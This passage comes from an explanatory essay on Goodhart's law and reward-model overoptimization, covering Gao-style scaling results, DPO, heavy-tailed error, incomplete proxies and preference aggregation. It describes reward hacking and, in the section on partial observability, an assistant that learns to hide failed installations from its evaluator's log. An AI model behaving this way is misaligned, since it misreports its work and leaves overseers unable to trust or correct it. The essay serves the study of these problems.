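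The second ceiling comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. Because rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the policy can expect only an average reward from an answer that was never compared. At best it finds the top answer among the roughly $2pM$ that are both relevant and compared. The best of $k$ draws from a normal distribution is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$ above average, which is why the logarithm appears.

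A policy can get close to these ceilings, for example by comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers. This takes about $M$ comparisons and ranks all the answers, and the policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant one. The logarithm of a square root is half the original logarithm, so for large budgets this strategy comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound. When labels are noisy, ranking the answers by the share of comparisons they win gives a rule of the same form.

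In this theory, limited data makes the gain level off but not fall. The proxy in the proof is an answer's average gold reward given the comparisons. Any policy's expected proxy score therefore equals its expected gold reward, so raising one can't lower the other. The gold reward can fall only if the proxy departs from this ideal, for example by giving high scores to unfamiliar answers on little evidence. In the terms used earlier, scarce data alone produces weak Goodhart here, while strong Goodhart also requires an overconfident learner.

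Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by repeating Gao's design on a larger scale. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-$N$ with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward reached. They also tried an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which reweights a fixed set of sampled answers by their proxy scores.

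For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best-of-$N$ peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$ and 80% for $\sqrt{M}$. The paper's headline range of 97% to 99% covers only noiseless labels. When noise changed about a third of the labels, the range was 94.7% to 96.3%.

These results convincingly rule out fast growth, but they are weaker evidence for the square root. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0% in the first case and fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The square root fit better for the two larger proxies when labels were noiseless. Each fit used only ten trained models, and the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range.

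Another limitation is that every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so adding data always meant adding prompts. The 600-comparison proxy was trained on two prompts and the 300,000-comparison proxy on 1,000. The greater variety of prompts may therefore account for much of the improvement.

Taken at face value and ignoring constants, the law implies that doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons, $M$, to the fourth power. Doubling the gain means doubling $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which multiplies $\ln M$ by four, and $4\ln M = \ln M^4$. At that rate, 600 comparisons would have to become about 130 billion. The chatbot company, with its 10,000 comparisons, would need $10^{16}$ and would also have to allow four times the KL divergence. The fitted curves include a free constant, so the fourth power follows from the theory's form and isn't a measured result.

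Ordinary sampling error is much easier to reduce with more data, since a hundred times as much cuts it to a tenth. Under this law, the same increase, from 600 comparisons to 60,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 31%.

The law also suggests that $K$ should grow in step with $\ln M$, since a smaller $K$ leaves information unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-$N$, $K$ is close to $\ln N - 1$ when $N$ is large, so the number of draws should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

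### Training without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model, which should make them resemble ordinary model fitting even more closely. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the usual aim of maximizing the average reward minus a penalty $\tau$ times the KL divergence. The policy that does this best gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\tau}$, where $r$ is the reward. Rearranging that expression gives

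$$r(y) = \tau \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{constant}$$

Any policy therefore implies a reward. If training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another, the implied difference in reward is $\tau \ln 4$. DPO adjusts the policy until the implied rewards predict which answers people preferred. This is a classification problem on a fixed set of comparisons.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human-written one in the dataset. This win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest held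 up better and showed little or no decline with IPO.

Gao's reinforcement-learning formula also fit these curves, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao found for best-of-$N$, did about as well, so the fit doesn't show that direct methods behave more like reinforcement learning.

The timing of the decline is harder to explain as ordinary overfitting. With weak penalties, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. Repeated training on the same examples, the usual cause of overfitting, can't explain a decline that starts before the model has seen most comparisons once. However, the starting model in such methods has usually already trained on the preferred answers, so the data isn't entirely new to it. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implied rewards on preference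 pairs had no visible relation to the win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the comparisons constrain the policy too little. Their smallest example has three possible answers and two comparisons, which contradict each other about whether the first answer is better than the second. If the starting policy gives those two answers equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The loss is therefore the same whether the trained policy gives each of them 50%, or gives each 1% and puts the other 98% on the third answer, which nobody has rated.

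More comparisons of the first two answers wouldn't change that, but comparisons that included the third would, because the problem is again one of coverage. In a small simulation with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

Later work supports the view that something besides a small sample is at fault. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines policies that, like real ones, can't represent every possible set of probabilities. DPO then finds the closest reward the policy can express, but which reward is closest can depend on which comparisons are in the data, a weakness shared by the straight line fitted to one hour of homework.

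*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reweights the comparisons during training and caps the weights. With a weak KL penalty, it reports no overoptimization over two passes through the data, as measured by a gold reward model. Its policies also stayed much closer to the starting model than those of rival methods, so some of the benefit may come from changing the model less.

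### The gap that the gold reward removes

Like Sohl-Dickstein, Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law. In the discussion of leogao's post, a commenter took up this remark and asked whether regularization might then be the general remedy for Goodhart's law. A reply thought it would help a lot but not be enough, because training on human feedback involves three gaps:

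- The train-test gap: the reward model and the policies trained on it are less reliable on cases unlike the training data.
- The data-model gap: the reward model doesn't capture its data perfectly.
- The intent-data gap: the data doesn't accurately reflect what people want, for instance because they choose answers that only look good.

More comparisons can narrow the first gap, provided they cover the answers that the optimizer moves toward. They can also narrow the second, although a bigger model may be needed too. Among Gao's proxies trained on 90,000 comparisons, the larger ones had a smaller $\beta$, so some of the overoptimization in these experiments came from proxies too small to learn what the labels contained. More comparisons of the same kind do not narrow the third gap.

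Gao's experiments have no third gap. The gold model both produces the labels and scores the final answers, so the labels can't misrepresent the goal. With enough comparisons, good coverage and a large enough proxy, the proxy would match the gold reward and overoptimization would disappear. Gao and colleagues call the absence of this gap the main limitation of their work. In the forum post, leogao wrote that the gap "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want.

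So the best-known overoptimization curves come from the setting closest to overfitting. The finding that more data helps is sound, but it concerns how closely a reward model matches its labels. The chatbot company could use it to estimate how many comparisons it needs to reproduce its raters' preferences, including any preference for answers that bluff.

Later studies have kept the design. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences among the things still to test. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains a gold evaluator on readers' votes on stories, then trains the proxies on pairs of stories relabeled by that evaluator, so the proxies learn from the votes only indirectly.

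The study by Rafailov and colleagues is a partial exception because its judge, GPT-4, didn't write the labels. Some of the decline the study found could come from disagreement between GPT-4 and the people who compared the summaries, and the experiment can't separate that from the effects of poor coverage.

The design is still useful because measuring a fall in the goal requires a way to score the goal, and a fixed model can score millions of answers cheaply. But the experiment doesn't check whether that model's scores are right. For the riddle, best-of-$N$ returned the usual solution, a sponge, after 10 draws, with a gold score of 0.48. After 30,000 draws it returned the pothole, which scored 0.55 and therefore counts as the better answer in the experiment.

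## Random measurement error under selection

Gao and colleagues connected the early gains on their curves with regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high proxy value also selects for positive random error. This looks the most like overfitting of the four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant list. It is also simple enough to work out exactly, because random error is the proxy's only flaw.

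Write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the goal and $X$ is an error independent of it. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected goal for an option that scores $u$ is

$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,u$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between options. It is one half if the goal and the error vary equally.

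Suppose the company's 1,000 chatbot versions do differ in helpfulness this time, and that helpfulness and error each have a variance of 1. The highest score will be about 4.6 on average. Half of that is error, so the winner's helpfulness will be about 2.3. The company will be disappointed if it expected 4.6, but a version picked at random would have averaged 0. Testing more versions would still help. With a million, the highest score would be about 6.9 and the winner's helpfulness about 3.4.

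### Errors that repeat

If the company measures each version nine times, with new questions and raters each time, and averages the results, the variance of the error falls to one ninth. The top score falls to about 3.4, but the winner's helpfulness rises to about 3.1, close to the 3.2 that perfect measurement would give.

This only works if each measurement draws a new error. Suppose the error comes from each version's tone, which is unrelated to helpfulness and raises or lowers every rater's score by the same amount. Each new measurement of a version then gives the same score as the first, so however often the company measures, it still picks a version with a score of 4.6 and a helpfulness of 2.3.

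The formula gives the same answer in both cases, but fresh error is sampling error, while persistent error is specification error, even though persistent error looks random across versions. If the company retested only its winner, the score would drop from 4.6 to about 2.3 if the error were fresh. With persistent error, the winner would score 4.6 again, and the company would not detect the error.

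Real errors often have both fresh and persistent parts. If each accounts for half the variance, unlimited measurement raises the winner's helpfulness only to about 2.6. The split depends on what the company repeats. One rater's fondness for long answers persists however many times the company asks that rater, but it averages out over many raters unless they share it.

Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the most fundamental variant and write that "it cannot be avoided". That is true of any inexact measure, but the source of the error determines how much harm the effect does and whether more data reduces it.

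### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the winner's disappointment the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three options that are all worth zero, each with an unbiased estimate whose standard deviation is 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

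Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported, because their simulation contained an error that they corrected in 2007. When the three true values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported, and the chance of picking the best option is 73%. When they are 3 apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the chance rises to 98%.

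Their Bayesian remedy is to adjust every estimate for its own noise, then choose the highest adjusted value. In the normal model, this means multiplying each score by the fraction above. If all the scores are equally noisy, the ranking doesn't change, so the company picks the same version but now expects 2.3 from it. If some scores are noisier than others, the choice can change too. A score of 4 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 2, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 2.4, making it the higher of the two.

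The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* similarly argues that the curse doesn't leave people who optimize worse off than people who don't.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the related term "Goodhart's curse", which Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* defines as the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. Sohl-Dickstein makes the same objection to this term, arguing that the optimizer's curse explains why the gap between proxy and goal grows, but not why performance on the goal gets worse in absolute terms.

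For independent error, a short proof largely supports him. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets it as an exercise. Suppose we accept only options that score above a threshold $t$. An option with error $x$ passes only if $V$ is above $t - x$, and keeping only the higher values of $V$ can't lower its average. This holds for every $x$, so the accepted options are on average at least as good as a random pick.

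So independent error alone can't produce the outcome that worries Sohl-Dickstein most, where the goal ends up worse than it would have been with no optimization. But the proof doesn't rule out the goal improving at first and then losing what it gained, which is still strong Goodhart.

### What a very high score is made of

Whether selecting for a high score also raises the goal depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose the score is the sum of the goal and an independent error, both follow a standard normal distribution, and the score is 10. A goal of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a goal of 0 with an error of 10, because normal distributions make extreme values rare. A very high score therefore comes with a high goal as well as a large error.

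Heavy-tailed distributions, whose tails shrink more slowly than any exponential curve, reverse this. A very high score is then more likely to come from one extreme value than from two fairly large ones, so nearly all of it comes from whichever component has the heavier tail. Among draws from a standard normal distribution that exceed 4, fewer than 1% exceed 5. If the chance of an error above $x$ is proportional to $x^{-2.5}$, a power law, then 57% of the errors above 4 also exceed 5, and 98% of those above 100 exceed 101.

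El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results for several error distributions. In two of their cases, the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of it. The table applies illustrative numbers to that setting and adds a column for normal error. The normal error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the exponential error has a mean of 0.1. The power-law error is never below 0.1 and exceeds $x$ with probability $(0.1/x)^{2.5}$.

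| Score needed to be accepted | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, exponential error | Average goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

An option with goal value $g$ passes a threshold $m$ if its error is above $m - g$, so better options can pass with smaller errors. With normal error, their relative chance of passing grows as the threshold rises. With exponential error, raising the threshold beyond 1 cuts every option's chance of passing by the same factor. The mix of accepted options then stays the same, so their average goal value levels off.

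With power-law error, the better option's advantage shrinks as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 2, an option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 1, and an option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 2, so the better option is 5.7 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 10, they need errors of at least 9 and 10, and the better option is only 1.3 times as likely to pass. Selection is then nearly random with respect to the goal, and the average goal value of the options that pass falls back toward the average before selection.

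If the goal can also take extreme values, the result depends on whether the goal or the error has the thicker tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both follow power laws and the goal's tail is thicker, the proxy becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the highest proxy values. If the error's tail is thicker, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated in that range.

They also warn, as a rough rule of thumb, that when errors are thick-tailed, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% may be counterproductive even if the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. In one of their own examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the rule would put the danger at about the top 1 in 256, but the harm starts only at around the top 1 in 4 million.

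A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests averaging many independent evaluations to smooth out heavy tails, but doubts that human ratings are ever independent enough. Even if the errors were independent, averaging would only partly help. Averaging nine measurements with the power-law error above makes a very large average error about 27 times rarer. The tail keeps its shape, however, so the goal would still fall back, but only under more extreme selection.

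### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Companies that train chatbots usually use a KL penalty instead of a threshold, hoping to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail to protect the goal when the reward's error is heavy-tailed.

Suppose that, under the starting policy, the probability of an answer with a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A new policy could give a probability of 1% to answers with rewards above 1,000, which would raise the average reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15. Giving a probability of 1 in 100,000 to answers with rewards above a million would raise the average by the same amount with a divergence of 0.0003. If the reward were instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average could rise by at most 0.55 at the first divergence and 0.02 at the second.

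The policy has barely changed, so its answers are almost always as helpful as before. If the goal is light-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast, the change in the goal approaches zero as the KL divergence does. The company would see an enormous reward, a tiny penalty and no improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the goal ends no lower than it began.

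Their main results need different assumptions:

| Optimization | Assumptions | Goal independent of error? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence close to zero | The proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean; the goal is light-tailed | Not required | Some policies get as much reward as one likes while the goal stays near its starting value |
| KL penalty made weaker and weaker | Goal and error are both light-tailed; the goal has no upper limit | Required | The goal of the best policy grows without limit |
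| Higher and higher threshold | The error is slightly more than heavy-tailed; the goal has a finite mean and a much lighter tail | Required | The goal returns to its average without selection |
| Higher and higher threshold | The error's tail is lighter than any exponential; the goal has a finite mean and no upper limit | Required | The goal grows without limit |

The first result shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under a fixed penalty, the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the goal might grow too. They worry more about training that holds the divergence fixed. They argue that a policy that already gets most of its reward from huge errors then gains more by making those errors larger than by keeping its other answers good.

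They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-generated texts were roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret, but the smaller model's scores for random strings also looked normal.

Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for strings that the larger model would score highly. The best one was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These reward models do not resemble the power-law example. But a light-tailed reward only suggests that the error is light-tailed, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings.

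### When the error depends on the goal

If reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal, the theorems predict that performance on the goal will keep rising, yet Gao and colleagues measured a fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because the features that earn an undeserved reward also make answers worse. They mention other possibilities, including that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones don't.

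Independence between the error and the goal is a demanding assumption, even when the errors look harmless. In one of the paper's examples, the goal is standard normal and the proxy measures it perfectly when it is above 1 or below −1. In between, the proxy has a normal error with mean zero and variance 4. If every option had that error, the expected goal would be a fifth of the proxy score and would grow with it without limit. Removing the error from the best options stops this growth, because almost every very high score then belongs to a mediocre option with a large error. The paper gives the limit of the expected goal as 0. It is actually 1, because options with a goal value near 1 need the smallest error to reach a very high score, but the expected goal stops growing either way.

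If the goal and the error are jointly normal, dependence can't cause a rise followed by a fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that, with $c$ the covariance between them, the average goal above a high threshold $m$ approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2 + c}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2 + 2c}\,m$$

They prove this for a goal that varies more than the error. In general, the expected goal is linear in the score, and the slope is negative only if $\sigma_V^2 + c$ is negative. In that case, the proxy would be negatively correlated with the goal from the start, so nobody with good data would choose it.

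Outside the normal case, error that depends on the goal can push the goal below its starting level, which independent error can't do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal is worse. Extreme scores then come mostly from terrible options, and the average goal falls without limit as selection gets stronger. Checking the mean and variance of the proxy's error would not reveal the danger.

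Majka and El-Mhamdi describe another case, in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the independent case.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* expects measurement error and true value to be dependent in practice. For example, when people rate complicated plans, both the plans' effects and the raters' mistakes are likely to vary more than they would for simple plans. Another commenter on the post describes a more extreme case, a proposal written to manipulate the expert who judges it. The proposal itself causes the expert's error, and a second reading would expose the expert to the same manipulation.

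## Proxies that measure the wrong thing

Optimizing a proxy can ruin the goal even if the proxy has no measurement error. Suppose a school divides 100 hours of teaching between arithmetic, which inspectors check, and everything else. If arithmetic gets $a$ hours and the other subjects get $b$, the value of what pupils learn is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so pupils learn more from the first hours on either side than from later ones. The school's proxy is $a$, which it can read off the timetable.

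| Arithmetic (the proxy) | Everything else | Learning (the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 30 | 70 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 70 | 30 | 13.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The first hour that the school moves from other subjects to arithmetic adds about 0.15 to learning and subtracts 0.05. The last hour adds 0.05 and subtracts 1, because it was the only hour left for all the other subjects.

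The school in this example never fitted anything to a sample. The sampling term is therefore zero in the inequality that bounded the loss by sampling error plus specification error, and the whole loss comes from specification error. For the same reason, the school could not have caught the problem by testing on held-out cases.

### What the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that this pattern is general under certain conditions. In their model, people value several attributes, and there is a limit on how much of everything can exist at once. The proxy rewards some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The optimizer raises the proxy until it reaches the highest value the limit allows.

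Their first result is that if this process converges, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and raise the proxy further. In the school example, all the hours go to arithmetic.

The harm depends on how low the ignored attributes can go. In the school example, they can't go below zero hours, so learning never falls below 10. The second result covers cases where they can fall much further. For any level of the goal, however terrible, optimizing the proxy will bring the goal down to that level or below if some ignored attribute can fall far enough.

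To put this in symbols, let $s$ be the state of the world, $U(s)$ the goal, and $C(s) \le 0$ the resource limit. Both $U$ and $C$ are continuous and increase with every attribute. The second result holds for every proxy that increases with the attributes it includes, exactly when the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is bounded for every $u$. In other words, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction must arrive somewhere impossible or somewhere bad.

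This condition holds, for example, when the goal is $-e^{-a} - e^{-b}$ with $a + b \le 0$ and both attributes can be negative. At $a = b = 0$ the goal is −2. Raising $a$ to 5 forces $b$ down to −5, which lowers the goal to about −148, and at $a = 10$ the goal is about −22,000. If $b$ could not go below −5, the goal would not fall below about −148.

The condition fails if the goal is $2a + b$ with $a + b \le 100$. Moving an hour from $b$ to $a$ then gains 2 and loses 1, so a school that counts only $a$ keeps improving, from 110 at (10, 90) to 200 at (100, 0). The proxy is as incomplete as before, but it does no harm because the ignored attribute never becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns or rising opportunity costs, in a suitably strong form, are enough for the condition to hold.

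They also study what happens if people can replace the proxy along the way. At each point, people choose a proxy that counts the attributes that would add most to the goal per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement as long as the optimizer doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to keep up. The school would count arithmetic hours until they reached 50 and then stop counting them. It would have to know that the two sides had become equally valuable at that point, and a count of arithmetic hours doesn't contain that information about the goal.

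### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

A designer might still hope to find an incomplete proxy that can never mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the goal. With $J$ for the average reward a policy earns, this means that there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

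$$J_{\text{goal}}(\pi) < J_{\text{goal}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for cleaning the attic, it scores higher for cleaning the attic alone, which is worth 1, than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which are worth 2 together, so this proxy is hackable.

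Rewarding a robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom looks safe, because a higher score never means less valuable work. A robot that cleans both rooms scores 2 and does work worth 2 or 3. A robot that cleans only one of them scores 1 and does work worth 1 or 2.

That changes once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans all three rooms with probability 90% and otherwise does nothing. Its average score is 1.8, and its work is worth 2.7 on average. A robot that always cleans just the attic and the bedroom scores 2, and its work is worth 2, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

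Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can vary continuously, as they can when a policy is a set of adjustable probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the goal does and those that give every policy the same score.

The argument is simplest when a robot can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow either the best plan or the worst one. Under the goal, cleaning the attic and the bedroom is worth as much as tossing a coin that picks the best plan two thirds of the time. Under the proxy, it is worth as much as tossing a coin that always picks the best plan. Any coin between those two, such as one that picks the best plan 90% of the time, is better than cleaning the attic and the bedroom under the goal but worse under the proxy. For a proxy to be unhackable, each policy must therefore be worth the same coin under the proxy as under the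 goal, so both rank the policies identically.

This standard is demanding because any reversal makes a proxy hackable, even a tiny one between two policies that training would never produce. It is therefore easy to read too much into the theorem. For any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

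*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what people worry about. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the goal are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the goal than the base policy did. By this definition, the attic-and-bedroom reward usually doesn't lead to reward hacking. A robot optimized for it does work worth at least 2, while a base policy of cleaning each room half the time would average 1.5.

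### Misspecified but harmless

The starting point matters when we compare results with a base policy. Suppose the school used only 30 of its 100 hours, 10 for arithmetic and 20 for the rest, which gives learning of 7.6. It could add 70 hours of arithmetic without cutting anything, and learning would rise to 13.4. If it then switched the other 20 hours to arithmetic, learning would fall to 10, which is still above the original 7.6.

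The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* uses this to explain why proxies do so much damage in practice. Its example is the old story of a Soviet factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails because managers judged it by the number it made. If the factory had been making giant useless nails, the same target would have improved both their number and their size. But organizations tend to make improvements that require no sacrifice as soon as they notice them, which leaves only trade-offs, where more of one thing means less of another. The factory then can't make more nails without giving something up, although doing so may be worthwhile for a while.

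The damage also depends on which decision the proxy guides. In the post's simplified factory, the number of machines affects the value of the output only by changing the number of nails, so counting nails is a good way to decide how many machines to buy, but a bad way to choose a mould, which also affects the nails' size.

One commenter on the post suggested that an overfitted neural network was a simpler example of Goodhart's law, with remedies readily available. The reply was that overfitting fits the post's model, but most of the usual solutions don't carry over to problems such as management. In the nail factory, for example, collecting more data wouldn't help, because the managers have already counted every nail and a second batch would be just as small.

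In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, AI researcher Stuart Armstrong agrees that maximizing a proxy will generally achieve less than maximizing the goal, but denies that the goal must eventually fall. For any proxy $U$ and goal $V$ that agree in ordinary circumstances but diverge under strong optimization, there is another goal, $V' = 2U - V$, that also agrees with the proxy in ordinary circumstances. Whenever $V$ is below the proxy, $V'$ exceeds the proxy by the same amount. If the proxy rises from 10 to 20 while $V$ falls from 10 to 5, $V'$ rises from 10 to 35.

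Commenters objected that this is cheating, and one compared it to drawing the bullseye after taking the shot. If the proxy is GDP and the goal is human flourishing, $V'$ is twice GDP minus human flourishing, which nobody wants. $V'$ keeps rising with the proxy because the proxy is part of its definition.

That is a good reason not to expect reverse Goodhart in practice, but it doesn't refute Armstrong's main claim. His construction shows that misspecification alone does not imply a fall in true value. For a fall to follow, something else must be true about what people value or about the world. One plausible candidate, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, is that people value many things, with diminishing returns, and those things compete for the same resources.

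Armstrong also gives a natural example, in which someone who cares about total welfare maximizes the welfare of whoever is worst off. This proxy is cautious because nobody can fall below the minimum, so raising the minimum guarantees everyone at least that much. If the worst-off of two people reaches 20, total welfare is at least 40. A cautious proxy limits how low the goal can get, but it doesn't guarantee improvement. Moving from welfare levels of 10 and 100 to 20 and 20 doubles the proxy but cuts the total from 110 to 40.

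### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The school chose its proxy by hand, whereas the chatbot company learns its proxy from people's judgments. Collecting enough judgments may fill in what one person forgets to mention, but it can't supply information that all of them lack.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did. Each evaluator forms a belief about the rest and judges the system by what it probably did. In one example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads a log of its work. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation doesn't show up in the log.

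In an illustrative example, a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with an error message −5, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0. Installation succeeds half the time. When the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant didn't try, and so values the outcome at −0.6.

| What the assistant does | Actual average value | Value as it appears to the evaluator |
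|---|---|---|
| Installs and reports errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on this evaluator's comparisons teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove that, with infinitely many comparisons, the standard method learns the values in the right-hand column, up to a constant. They assume that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that the evaluator's choices follow the usual model of pairwise comparisons. The reward model would also predict new comparisons as well as any model could. Training would favor honest reporting here only if the evaluator thought a silent log meant a hidden failure more than 83% of the time.

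An evaluator can also be too suspicious. In a companion example, a successful installation logs nothing by default, so the evaluator suspects that the assistant skipped the work. The assistant then learns to produce long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the system sacrifices real value to stop people underestimating it. They call hiding errors deceptive inflation, meaning that the system makes people overestimate it more. They prove that if training on such feedback favours a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the favoured policy must show at least one of these faults.

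If the company knew exactly what its evaluators believed, it could try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the goal completely and sometimes can't. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the comparisons reveal only an average of what those two outcomes are worth to the evaluator. A reward function that puts a huge value on success with error messages switched off might therefore produce the same comparisons as one that doesn't. In four small simulations, correcting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best action three times, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. The standard method never led to the best action.

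### Raters who disagree

Even people who have all the relevant information may want different things. A company that pools their comparisons is in effect applying a voting rule, often without having chosen it. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference learning implicitly uses the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the alternatives.

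One of their examples is a chatbot for students, some of whom need to hear about Pell Grants, which the US government gives to students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of students who could get a grant and −1 to the other 80%, who find it a distraction. On average, including it gains 1.2 per student. But 80% of comparisons favour the answer without it, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher. If the information were worth 100 to the students who need it, the comparisons would be the same.

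To see the difference in symbols, let $z$ stand for whatever varies between raters and the company doesn't record, and $u(a, z)$ for the value of option $a$ to a rater of type $z$. The average benefit and the Borda count are

$$E_z[u(a,z)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad E_z[F_z(u(a,z))]$$

where $F_z(x)$ is the share of options that are worth less than $x$ to that type of rater. Since $F_z$ can't exceed 1, being far better than everything else counts for no more than being slightly better.

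A company that wanted majority rule instead of average benefit would not get it either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% of the time against A and every time against C, so its average is 70% and the Borda count ranks it first.

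If the company had never included C in its comparisons, A would have won. The reward model's choice between two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the company asked about. More comparisons from the same pool would only make the estimates of these percentages more precise. The result is an error only if the company wanted something other than the Borda winner.

### More approval, the same number of correct answers

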